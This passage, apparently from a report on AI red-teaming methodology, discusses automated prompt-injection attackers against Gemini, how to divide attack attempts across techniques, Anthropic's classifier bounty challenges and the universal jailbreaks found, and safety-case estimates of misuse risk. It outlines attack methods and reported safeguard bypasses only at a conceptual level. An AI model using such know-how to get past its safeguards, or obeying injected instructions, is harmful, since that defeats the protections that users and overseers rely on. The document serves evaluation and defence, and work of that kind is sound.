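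AutoPI can instead continue until it has used every attempt, which would take about 500,000 agent runs on these scenarios, compared with 305,400 in the sweep. That would remove the effect of order, but each sub-technique would still get at most four attempts per scenario. Four failures by one attacking model are weak evidence that a technique doesn't work, because fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeals never succeeded in the sweep but each succeeded for at least one of the other attackers.

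## How Google tests Gemini, and how a campaign divides its attempts

Four attempts are often too few to tell whether a technique works, but a tester who gives hundreds of attempts to every technique in every scenario will soon run out of time or money. Google's tests of its Gemini models are useful for studying this trade-off because Google has run several kinds of attacker against Gemini, with quite different results.

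### Google's four attackers

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests Gemini as an agent with access to a person's data. In the basic scenario, the user's conversation with the agent contains private information. The attacker emails the user a prompt injection, and the attack succeeds if the agent reads the email and then sends the private information to the attacker.

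Google uses four automated attackers: Actor Critic, Beam Search, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) and Linear Generation. They differ in how they write the injection and what feedback they get from Gemini. Actor Critic uses a language model to write the injection, then revises it based on the probability that Gemini would carry out the attack. Beam Search starts with a plain instruction and adds random tokens to the end. According to Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Beam Search keeps the tokens if they raise the probability of success, and otherwise removes them and tries others. Google adapted TAP, the tree search that AI4I used for jailbreaks, to look for security violations instead of harmful text. Like Actor Critic, TAP writes in ordinary language, but it receives only Gemini's text output and no probabilities.

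Actor Critic and Beam Search rely on probabilities that an outsider would rarely see, so they use more information than most real attackers have. TAP is closer to a person experimenting with the public product. Running several attackers can also find weaknesses that any one method would miss. For example, an attacker that writes only fluent English won't find nonsense strings that change the agent's behaviour, and AutoPI excludes such strings from its search.

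Google tested eight defences, first with static attacks, which took no account of the defences, and then with attacks adapted to each one. The adapted attacks did at least as well as the static ones in 16 of 24 comparisons and worse in the other eight. Those eight results are odd because an attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore it and use the original attack. Some of them may be due to chance, but an attacker can also do worse by adapting if it uses its attempts to get around a defence that the original attack would have beaten anyway. These results are a reason to keep the static attacks in the test and to judge each defence by whichever attack did better.

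### What fine-tuning gained

Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks so that it would ignore injected instructions and carry on with the user's task. Damianakis and Psounis note that Google trains on a broad variety of attacks because a model trained on hand-written ones may not resist attacks it hasn't seen.

On average, attacks succeeded about 47% less often against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0. But this average includes weak attacks as well as strong ones, and a real attacker would use whatever works best. In the tests that involved a calendar, TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time. For someone who wanted to connect Gemini to their calendar, that result was much more informative than the average.

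The training looked far more effective against an older set of attacks, whose success rate fell from 92% to 18%, a relative drop of about 80%. Anyone who replayed only those attacks would have thought the training had removed most of the problem, but attackers that could search again still found plenty of injections that worked.

Even the 47% may make Gemini 2.5 look more resistant than it is, because Google used the same attack algorithms in training and testing. Gemini 2.5 may have learned to resist the kinds of text these algorithms tend to produce, much as GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise GPT-Red's attacks. The two versions of Gemini also differ in more than their training against injections, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that training.

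### A reward for new techniques

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concerns one of several Gemini 4 models. When Google assesses safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, it evaluates coverage separately from adversarial robustness. For prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis report that by October 2026 Google was also rewarding its automated red teamer for finding fundamentally different manipulation techniques rather than new wordings.

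This removes the incentive to keep rewording an attack that already works, but Google still needs a rule for deciding what is new. Damianakis and Psounis point out that developers often use strategies that are unpublished or partly specific to one target, so outsiders cannot compare Google's coverage with AutoPI's coverage of 31 out of 34 techniques.

Rewarding only novelty would have the opposite weakness to rewarding success. After a technique had worked once, the attacker would gain nothing by testing how many other scenarios it could break. A tester has to keep using the same technique to learn that.

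### How a restricted attacker can do better

Google's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, an earlier and presumably smaller model, show how much this can matter. A general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts succeeded in 40% of a set of tool-use scenarios, while one restricted to turn injection (faking part of the conversation) succeeded in 64%.

The restricted attacker must have succeeded where the general one failed in at least 24% of all scenarios. A person who ran both attackers would have broken at least 64% of the scenarios, and possibly all of them, since the two success rates add up to more than 100%. The model's survival rate would then be between zero and 36%, while a developer who had seen only the general result would have reported 60%.

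The simplest explanation is that the general attacker spread its attempts across too many techniques. Suppose in some scenario turn injection has a 1% chance of success per attempt and nothing else works. If the general attacker divides 150 attempts evenly among 34 techniques, it tries turn injection four or five times and has about a 4% chance of success. The restricted attacker uses all 150 on turn injection and has a 78% chance.

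The reported figures fit a milder version of this. Suppose both attackers had 150 attempts, every scenario was equally vulnerable to turn injection, and attempts were independent. If p is the chance that one turn injection attempt succeeds, the share of scenarios still unbroken after 150 attempts is (1 − p)^150 = 0.36, and after 75 attempts it is the square root of that, 0.6. The general attacker would therefore have got its result by spending half its attempts on turn injection, even if all the others failed. If some of the others worked, or if some scenarios were easier than others, it must have spent fewer than half its attempts on turn injection.

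Learning from failure can widen the gap, because a technique might need many revisions before it works at all, for instance when the attacker has to get an unusual format exactly right. If a technique always fails for the first 20 attempts and then succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker that makes 150 attempts with it will almost certainly succeed, while one that tries each technique only four or five times never will. Scoring can make this worse. A tree search that keeps only the four most promising prompts will drop a technique whose early versions all score badly, and the attacker may never return to it.

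AutoPI's sweep resembles the restricted attacker in that each revision must stay within its sub-technique, but it is much less persistent because it makes only three revisions.

There are two reasons for caution about the Gemini figures. First, Damianakis and Psounis give the limit of 150 attempts only for the general attacker, so a larger budget could explain some of the restricted attacker's lead. Second, if Google chose turn injection by running many restricted attackers and picking the best, luck would have helped the winner. For example, if 34 restricted attackers each had an even chance of breaking each of 40 scenarios, the best of them would typically break about two-thirds. The scenarios it broke would still be broken, but it would probably do worse on new ones, and a second run on those would show by how much.

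The result means that developers can't assume a strong search is a thorough one. A general attacker that fails may have tried the most dangerous technique only a handful of times. Developers can check for this by recording how many attempts each technique received, which takes almost no effort.

### Dividing 10,000 attempts

Giving every technique its own persistent attacker would solve the problem, but with 34 techniques, 40 scenarios and 150 attempts at each combination, it would take 204,000 attempts. Most developers would want to test broadly first and then concentrate on the weaknesses they find.

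Suppose a developer can make 10,000 attempts and has 34 techniques, the number in PIAtlas. (The other numbers in this example are invented.) Trying each technique once in each of 40 scenarios fills a grid of 34 × 40 = 1,360 cells and leaves 8,640 attempts. If the developer divides these among the most promising tenth of the cells, each of those 136 cells gets about 63 more.

Concentrating attempts helps much more if the cells chosen from the sweep are the right ones. If an attack has a 5% chance of success per attempt in some cell, 63 attempts there give a 96% chance of at least one success. Spreading all 10,000 attempts evenly would put only seven in that cell, which lowers the chance to 30%.

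The sweep also has to be fairly coarse. Trying each of PIAtlas's 132 sub-techniques once in 40 scenarios would take 5,280 attempts, more than half the budget, leaving only about nine attempts for each of the most promising tenth of the cells. But a coarse sweep tests each technique with whichever version the attacker happens to write, which may be a poor one.

Attempts also differ in how much computation they take. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that one AutoPI attempt takes 0.6 seconds of graphics processor time, while the three other attackers they tested take between 2.9 and 14.5 seconds, including any training. The processor time for 10,000 AutoPI attempts would cover only about 400 from the most compute-intensive attacker. That attacker could still be a good choice for the concentrated stage, since Climbing the Hill often succeeds on its first attempt, but it would be a poor choice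 for a sweep, because an attacker trained to rely on claims of authority may not write good prompts using the other techniques.

### What this plan would miss

The sweep's single attempt gives little information about a cell. If the chance of success is 5%, the attempt will fail 19 times out of 20. The developer therefore has to rank most cells by near misses, such as an agent that drafted the attacker's email but didn't send it. If near misses don't predict later success, a vulnerable cell where the sweep's attempt failed has only about a one-in-ten chance of being tested further.

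The developer can also miss whole techniques this way. Suppose a technique has a 2% chance of success per attempt in every scenario and produces no near misses, because the agent simply ignores the attempts that fail. The sweep tries it once in each of 40 scenarios and has a 45% chance of producing no successes (0.98^40 = 0.45), in which case the developer would drop the technique. Yet an attacker who used only this technique, with 63 attempts per scenario, would break about 72% of the scenarios. Much the same happened with turn injection, except that here the developer would never know that the dropped technique was effective.

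The developer can reduce this risk by reserving some attempts for techniques that looked weak. If 20 of the 34 techniques had no success in the sweep, reserving 2,000 attempts would give each of them another 100. The chance that the hidden technique still has no success would fall to 0.98^140, or about 6%. Sweeping twice is simpler, but lowers the chance only to 20%. The table compares the three plans.

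| Plan (invented) | Sweep | Reserve | Attempts at each promising cell | Chance of breaking a promising cell, at 2% per attempt | Chance of missing the hidden technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sweep | 1,360 | 0 | 63 | 72% | 45% |
| Two sweeps | 2,720 | 0 | 53 | 66% | 20% |
| One sweep and a reserve | 1,360 | 2,000 | 48 | 62% | 6% |

The reserve leaves each promising cell with 15 fewer attempts, which makes it a little less likely to break. That seems worthwhile here, because the developer is far less likely to overlook a technique that could break most of the scenarios. The chance of a break falls by ten percentage points in cells that are hard to break anyway, and only from 96% to 91% in cells with a 5% chance per attempt.

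It is better to use the reserve right after the sweep, before choosing which cells to concentrate on. A developer who uses it last may find a new technique and have no attempts left to explore it.

How to divide the 100 attempts depends on why the technique looked weak. If it works in only a few scenarios, the attacker should spread the attempts across many scenarios. If it needs revision before it works, two or three tries per scenario are too few to get past the early failures, and it would be better to make 20 attempts in each of five scenarios. A developer who doesn't know which is true could reasonably do some of both.

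A reserve can still miss techniques that rarely work. A technique that works once in a thousand attempts has only a 13% chance of succeeding at least once in 140 attempts, but a 63% chance in 1,000. The example also keeps each scenario's chance of success fixed, whereas a good attacker improves with practice. If anything, that strengthens the case for giving some neglected techniques many attempts.

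### Finding weaknesses or measuring a success rate

The most promising cells may cluster in a few scenarios. Each scenario has 34 cells, so all 136 could come from four easy scenarios. The developer would then learn a lot about how to break those four, but the other 36 would receive only one attempt per technique.

Clustering attempts on a few scenarios can be fine if the purpose is to find things to fix. But it makes the campaign unreliable as a measurement, because ASR@k assumes that every scenario gets up to k attempts. If four scenarios got about 2,200 attempts each and the rest got 34 each, the share of scenarios broken wouldn't show how often an attacker would succeed with any given number of attempts per scenario.

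To measure a success rate, the developer can choose the most promising techniques separately in each scenario. With 10,000 attempts and 40 scenarios, each scenario gets 250. The sweep uses 34 and the reserve 50, which leaves 166 for the three most promising techniques, or about 55 each. The share of scenarios broken is ASR@250 for this attacker. Another developer could repeat the test on a different model.

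The reserve can also help with measurement if the developer assigns it at random. In each scenario, the developer would randomly pick one of the 31 techniques that didn't make the top three and try it 50 times. If none of these 40 attacks succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the share of neglected cells that would break within 50 attempts would be 7.2%, by the exact version of the rule of three. There are 1,240 neglected cells, so the campaign could still have missed nearly 90 that would break.

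But random choice is worse at finding any particular weakness. It would expose the hidden technique from the earlier example only 56% of the time, compared with 87% if the developer gave 100 attempts to every technique that had failed in the sweep. A developer who mainly wants to fix the model should probably target those techniques, but needs the random sample to estimate how much the campaign may have missed.

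### Attacks that are not on the list

A campaign can't find a technique that its sweep leaves out, however it divides its attempts. Combinations of techniques are the most obvious gap, since sweeping every pair of PIAtlas's sub-techniques across 40 scenarios would take about 346,000 attempts. AutoPI also uses the attacker's goal and injection location set by the benchmark, and it attacks only with text. It would therefore miss a weakness that depended on where or when the agent encountered the injection, or on an altered image.

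People are useful here because they can try attacks that aren't on the list. In a 2026 post about Workspace, its office software, Google says that it looks for new kinds of attack through internal and external programmes and catalogues what they find. Specialised human red teams also simulate attacks on its products. Once a person has found a new technique, testing it widely takes little work. Adding it to the invented sweep would take 40 attempts, one for each scenario, and an automated attacker could do the rest of the testing.

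Outside testers may also choose scenarios that a developer hasn't thought of. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, using attacks based on real ones PromptArmor has studied. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, another of Google's models. PromptArmor has an interest in that claim because it sells security services, but if the claim is right, Carbon would have had a perfect score on every other known benchmark.

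It is harder to say how much of the budget should go to people. They cost far more per attempt, and their results depend heavily on who takes part, as in the Gray Swan competition. They add little on scenarios that a program can break in 20 attempts, so it makes sense to have them work on those that the automated attackers failed to break. If they succeed, the developer learns about both the model and the gaps in the automated search.

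### Retesting after each fix

After a developer fixes a weakness, the easiest check is to replay the attacks that exposed it. This can make the fix look more effective than it is, as with Gemini's improvement from 92% to 18% on old attacks. A better retest uses an attacker that is limited to the technique the fix targets but can adapt to the fix, and that gets at least as many attempts as before. In the invented campaign with one sweep, this means at least 63 attempts in each scenario where the technique had worked, or at least 2,520 in total if it had worked in all 40.

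The developer should also repeat the sweep, because Anthropic found that training against one technique can make a model more vulnerable to another. Another sweep takes 1,360 attempts, so checking a single fix can take up to 3,880 in total. A developer who has used all 10,000 attempts to look for weaknesses has none left to test whether the repairs worked.

Google DeepMind (2025) says it built an automated red team partly because finding weaknesses by hand is slow and models change quickly. An automated attacker can run the same campaign on every new version, and the developer can compare the results if the attacker and its budget stay the same.

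The attacker also has to change eventually, or the model will have trained against everything the attacker can do. Google could get a cleaner result from its existing attackers by training Gemini on attacks from three of its four algorithms and testing it with the fourth, then repeating this with a different algorithm left out each time. If the attack success rate fell about as much for the left-out algorithm as for the other three, that would be good evidence that Gemini had learned something more general than how to resist the attacks it was trained on.

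## What a red-team campaign can support in a safety claim

When a red team fails to break a model, the developer must decide what safety claim that failure supports. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a useful case because Anthropic has tested several versions and reported both successful and failed attacks. The classifiers filter inputs and outputs to block material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model generated from a constitution, a written list of permitted and prohibited content.

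### A prototype that held and a revision that broke

Anthropic designed the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across nearly all the harmful requests in a defined set. The paper explains that someone without expertise would need detailed, correct answers to many questions to build a weapon, and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

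To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and 183 took an active part. Participants had two months and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten set questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that the model gave without safeguards. Over more than 3,000 hours of work, participants submitted 113 reports. None of the reports got answers to all ten questions, and nine got answers to more than six. When an answer had to have as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report got answers to more than five.

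The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to release. Anthropic built a revised version with smaller classifiers that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It reduced the success rate of about 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Those prompts were static, so in February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak the revised version on eight questions about chemical weapons.

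According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

The two versions could have been equally strong, even though participants found a universal jailbreak only in the revised one. If participants find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still find none in about 28% of campaigns lasting 4,720 hours, the best estimate for the prototype test. The two tests also differed in their questions, prizes and feedback.

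The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, because a method that gets answers to only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The nine reports that got answers to more than six questions partly support his objection. However, Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports had mostly exploited the automatic grading, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than they appeared. Anthropic's later tests count partial successes separately.

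### What later versions and attackers found

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later systems in a similar bounty programme, again with eight questions. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer at least six of the questions with half the detail the unguarded model gives.

| System | Queries by red teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
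|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One filter that reads request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. This system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one success. At the last-generation rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is therefore plausible, but these counts alone don't firmly establish it.

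The two-stage system shows how much a result can depend on who is attacking. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A report on the bounty programme alone would have been accurate but misleading about the system's strength.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced what it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The institute described the defence by citing its record in the public challenge, so the announcement doesn't establish how well the newer production system would withstand the attack.

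### From an attacker's effort to expected harm

A safety case is an argument that a model is safe enough to release, and hours of failed attacks don't make that argument on their own. Following a British defence standard, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. If a model can't give dangerous help, the developer can argue from that inability. Otherwise, the argument has to rest on the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes developers as only beginning to use tests of safeguards to estimate the remaining risk.

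Sharma and colleagues modeled a weapons project as a series of steps. They assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, because their most successful participant had obtained six fully detailed answers out of ten. If the attacker needs a detailed answer to complete each step, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, and the chance of completing 20 is about 0.004%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker cannot get a missing answer elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues present their model as an illustration, not an estimate.

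*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller argument, in which a hypothetical developer wants to show that an assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a set threshold. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Members of a red team then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each person has gotten the model to fulfill after each hour of work. This produces a curve for each red teamer instead of a single pass or fail. Partial answers earn partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards.

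A model of misuse then converts the extra time into a lower chance of success. Let Q be the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The chance of success after a given time, p, then satisfies

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

Safeguards delay a novice in getting a given number of answers, but they don't change what the novice can achieve with those answers. The expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year, times the average chance of success, times the harm from each success. Subtracting the harm expected without the assistant gives the assistant's contribution.

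Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year and abandon half of them after 30 days and the other half after 90. Suppose also that getting past the safeguards takes two days for every day of useful work, so novices get as much done in 90 days with safeguards as in 30 days without them. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Assistant | Chance of success in 30 days | Chance of success in 90 days | Expected successes per year |
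|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.06 |
| Without safeguards | 1% | 4% | 0.50 |
| With safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | 0.12 |

The assistant adds 0.44 successes a year without safeguards and 0.06 with them. The safeguards therefore remove about 86% of the added risk, even though every novice can eventually get past them.

The four universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's last-generation system took an average of 27 hours each to find, according to the people who found them. If a novice could find one as quickly and then use it freely, the safeguards would add about three and a half working days to a project that lasts weeks or months. In the invented example, this one-time delay would remove far less of the risk than a delay that grows with every request. Most novices would take longer, and the average covers only successful searches. But once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can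 use it without searching for one themselves.

A successful jailbreak may also produce worse answers than the unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions, using two attacks of the kind that got past the older classifiers. The model answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, but only 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Counting both attacks simply as successes would hide a large difference in how useful they are to an attacker.

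### The conditions behind the estimate

The developer has to support each number in the safety case separately. It has to show that the requests represent what novices would ask, and that the red teamers are on average more capable than novices, with at least the same resources and a strong incentive to succeed. The developer also shouldn't train the safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through the same routine repairs that it will make after release. Otherwise the safeguards may learn to stop only this red team.

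Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false. For example, it assumes attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. They argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk, but warn that doing this too often amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies unnecessarily.

Clymer and colleagues also expect the safeguards to weaken after release, as more people attack them and share what works. The developer keeps the red team working, has it look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, and promises to respond within a month if the estimated risk approaches the threshold. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly removes all protection, but the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attempts to cause harm take time, so a one-month response is fast enough. It would be too slow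 for a harm that someone could cause in days or with only a few answers, and Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

This argument follows five steps that the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends. Developers should state which attackers they have in mind and what the safeguards must prevent, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The evidence can include static prompt sets and red teaming. The institute wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or review it.

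### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new attack, roughly 40 times the effort. By the time of the report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

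Progress has been uneven, even within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of the institute's red team, reports that attackers needed about five hours to get a model to assist with biological misuse and about ten minutes to get other harmful content. Open-weight models are especially vulnerable because users can switch off filters and easily remove the model's training to refuse.

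More recently, in 2026, a jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse took six hours to develop. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports a time of about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

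A successful attack puts an upper limit on the effort required. Six hours of expert work were enough to break GPT-5.5's safeguards as tested, and a different expert might have needed only two. To argue that attackers need at least six hours, a developer would have to show that good attackers fail when given less time, which takes many attempts by different people. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, which is reasonable if the novice has to find the jailbreak alone.

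### Claims from weakest to strongest

Developers can make at least five kinds of claim about resistance to attack. The percentages and prices in the table are invented. The order is approximate because a low failure rate among ordinary users and a low success rate for an attacker describe different groups of people.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model failed on 2% of these prompts | Results on the full set, and a judge with known error rates |
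| Ordinary users get harmful help in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations | A large random sample of real use, which the developer repeats as use changes |
| Outside testers with black-box access and two months break at most 5% of these scenarios | Attackers at least that capable, who adapt to the current safeguards and use the whole budget, with enough scenarios and repeated campaigns to support the rate |
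| Every attack costs at least $10,000 | Failure of all the cheaper approaches, including public jailbreaks, automated search and skilled people, plus a reason to think that attackers can't share a success cheaply |
| No attack is possible | A proof that covers every possible input, or a design that makes the harmful outcome impossible |

A large prompt set supports the first claim directly, and the rule of three can extend it to similar prompts. The second claim requires data from actual use. Cunningham and colleagues ran the production classifiers on a month of real traffic, without letting them block anything, and found they would have refused 0.05% of requests. This result is good evidence about inconvenience to ordinary users, but not about attackers.

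Anthropic's bounty tests fit the third claim best. The prototype result supports the statement that 183 active participants, with a top prize of $15,000 and two months to work, didn't find a method that met the criterion for all ten questions. A claim about future attackers is less certain, because this was one campaign and the participants may have tried many of the same ideas. Success at one budget is also weak evidence of success at another, as the attempt curves for prompt injection showed.

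In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate a minimum cost of jailbreaking four models. It tested 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines success as a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 broke in every domain for $58, and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

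If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the share of such attacks that would work is probably below about 0.3%, so a random searcher should expect to need more than 300 tries. That gives a minimum cost for random search with FAR.AI's tools, but not for attacks by experts. If an expert charges $200 an hour and succeeds in six hours, the attack costs $1,200, however expensive random search would be. FAR.AI makes the same distinction and says its result doesn't certify either model as secure. For some of the models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

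Testing can't establish the last claim because it covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and an attacker can search the rest. If a model recognises 100,000 different tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens, while participants in Anthropic's public challenge had a little over 300,000 conversations.

Developers can sometimes rule out an attack by design, without testing every input. If an agent has no means of sending email, no prompt injection can make it send one, provided the surrounding software works as intended. Jailbreaks are harder to rule out by design because the harmful outcome is information. A proof would need an exact definition of harmful help that covers every paraphrase and every combination of individually harmless answers that is harmful as a whole, and nobody has a satisfactory definition.

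### What an honest report states

Readers can't tell which of these claims a result supports unless they know how the testers got it. The right-hand column shows how much can depend on each item.

| What to state | Why it mattered in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|
| Requests: their number, subjects and selection | Against the prototype, only four reports answered the hardest question, but more than 30 answered the easiest |
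| Techniques: those tried, the attempts each received and those that worked | Anthropic named the most successful strategies in the public challenge, but not how many attempts each had received |
| Attackers: their number, skill and pay | The 339 participants in the public challenge match the number who passed its first question, so people who failed it may be missing |
| Access: what attackers knew and what feedback they got | An automatic grader told participants in the public challenge whether an answer had passed |
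| Attempts: queries, hours and computing | The prototype estimate ranges from 3,242 to 7,417 hours and relies partly on participants' own reports |
| Stopping rule: when testing ended and why | A five-day public challenge would have ended with no successes |
| Judge: the standard for success and the known errors | The grader in the public challenge refused to grade about 10% of submissions for one question |
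| Version: the exact model and filters | The prototype and the revised version used different classifiers |
| Safeguards: everything that was active, its settings and how often it refused harmless requests | The prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic |

Reports should also include failures that the developer attributes to something other than the model. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak of the prototype, but had been helped by a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues reasonably excluded this result from a test of the classifiers, but a claim about the whole system would have to account for it, because an attacker can use a software fault as easily as a weakness in the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues later listed reliable infrastructure as a security requirement for this reason.

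The definition of a universal jailbreak needs the same care. Sharma and colleagues required a jailbreak to produce answers to all ten questions, each with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answer, while FAR.AI requires success on more than three-quarters of requests. A model could therefore have no universal jailbreaks by one standard and several by the other.

### Real attackers get caught

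Developers can fairly object that many red-team tests are too generous to the attacker. Anthropic says its public challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those users found. Participants averaged almost 900 conversations each, and an ordinary account with that many suspicious requests would probably attract attention.

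There is good reason to measure the effect of getting caught rather than assume it. Clymer and colleagues would let red teamers keep their accounts during the main test, tell them when they would have lost one, and add the time needed to replace it. A separate team would measure that time by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts would adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. If replacing an account takes two days and an attack uses up five accounts, the developer can claim credit for the ten days the safeguards added.

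Bans have less effect on someone who buys or copies a working jailbreak. That person may never trigger the filter, since the jailbreak works by getting past it, and the search for the jailbreak may have happened on someone else's account. Some features of these tests also made them harder for attackers than real conditions. Anthropic's bounty programmes lasted for a limited time and offered limited prizes, while a released system faces many more people for as long as it remains available.

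### There is always a stronger attacker

Another objection is that a critic can answer every failed attack by demanding a stronger one, and no developer could satisfy that demand. But the history of Constitutional Classifiers shows that the demand can be reasonable, since experts with automated tools succeeded against the two-stage system after bounty hunters had failed.

If a developer claims that no attack is possible, it is fair to demand open-ended testing. For a narrower claim, the developer can name the attacker in advance and stop once the test has covered that attacker with some margin. Clymer and colleagues' safety case is about novices, so they ask for red teamers who are more capable than novices, not for the best in the world. A developer worried about governments or organised criminals would need a much stronger team, and might find that no affordable test was strong enough.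 The developer should then report that, or avoid relying on the safeguards against those attackers.

A developer can also make a safety case without assuming that the safeguards will hold. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the safeguards fail completely and the developer still has time to act. The UK AI Security Institute also argues that good safeguards can delay misuse while society prepares for it, even if every system eventually breaks. Both arguments reduce the need for an unbeatable test, but they depend on the developer finding out about the break. A jailbreak that its discoverer keeps private and that no filter flags could go unnoticed for much longer than a month.

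The attacker named in a safety claim also becomes more capable over time. An automated method that only specialists can run today may become a free program that any novice can use, and the red team would then no longer be more capable than the attackers it represents. A claim about novices therefore needs a date and a schedule for retesting, even if the model and its safeguards don't change.
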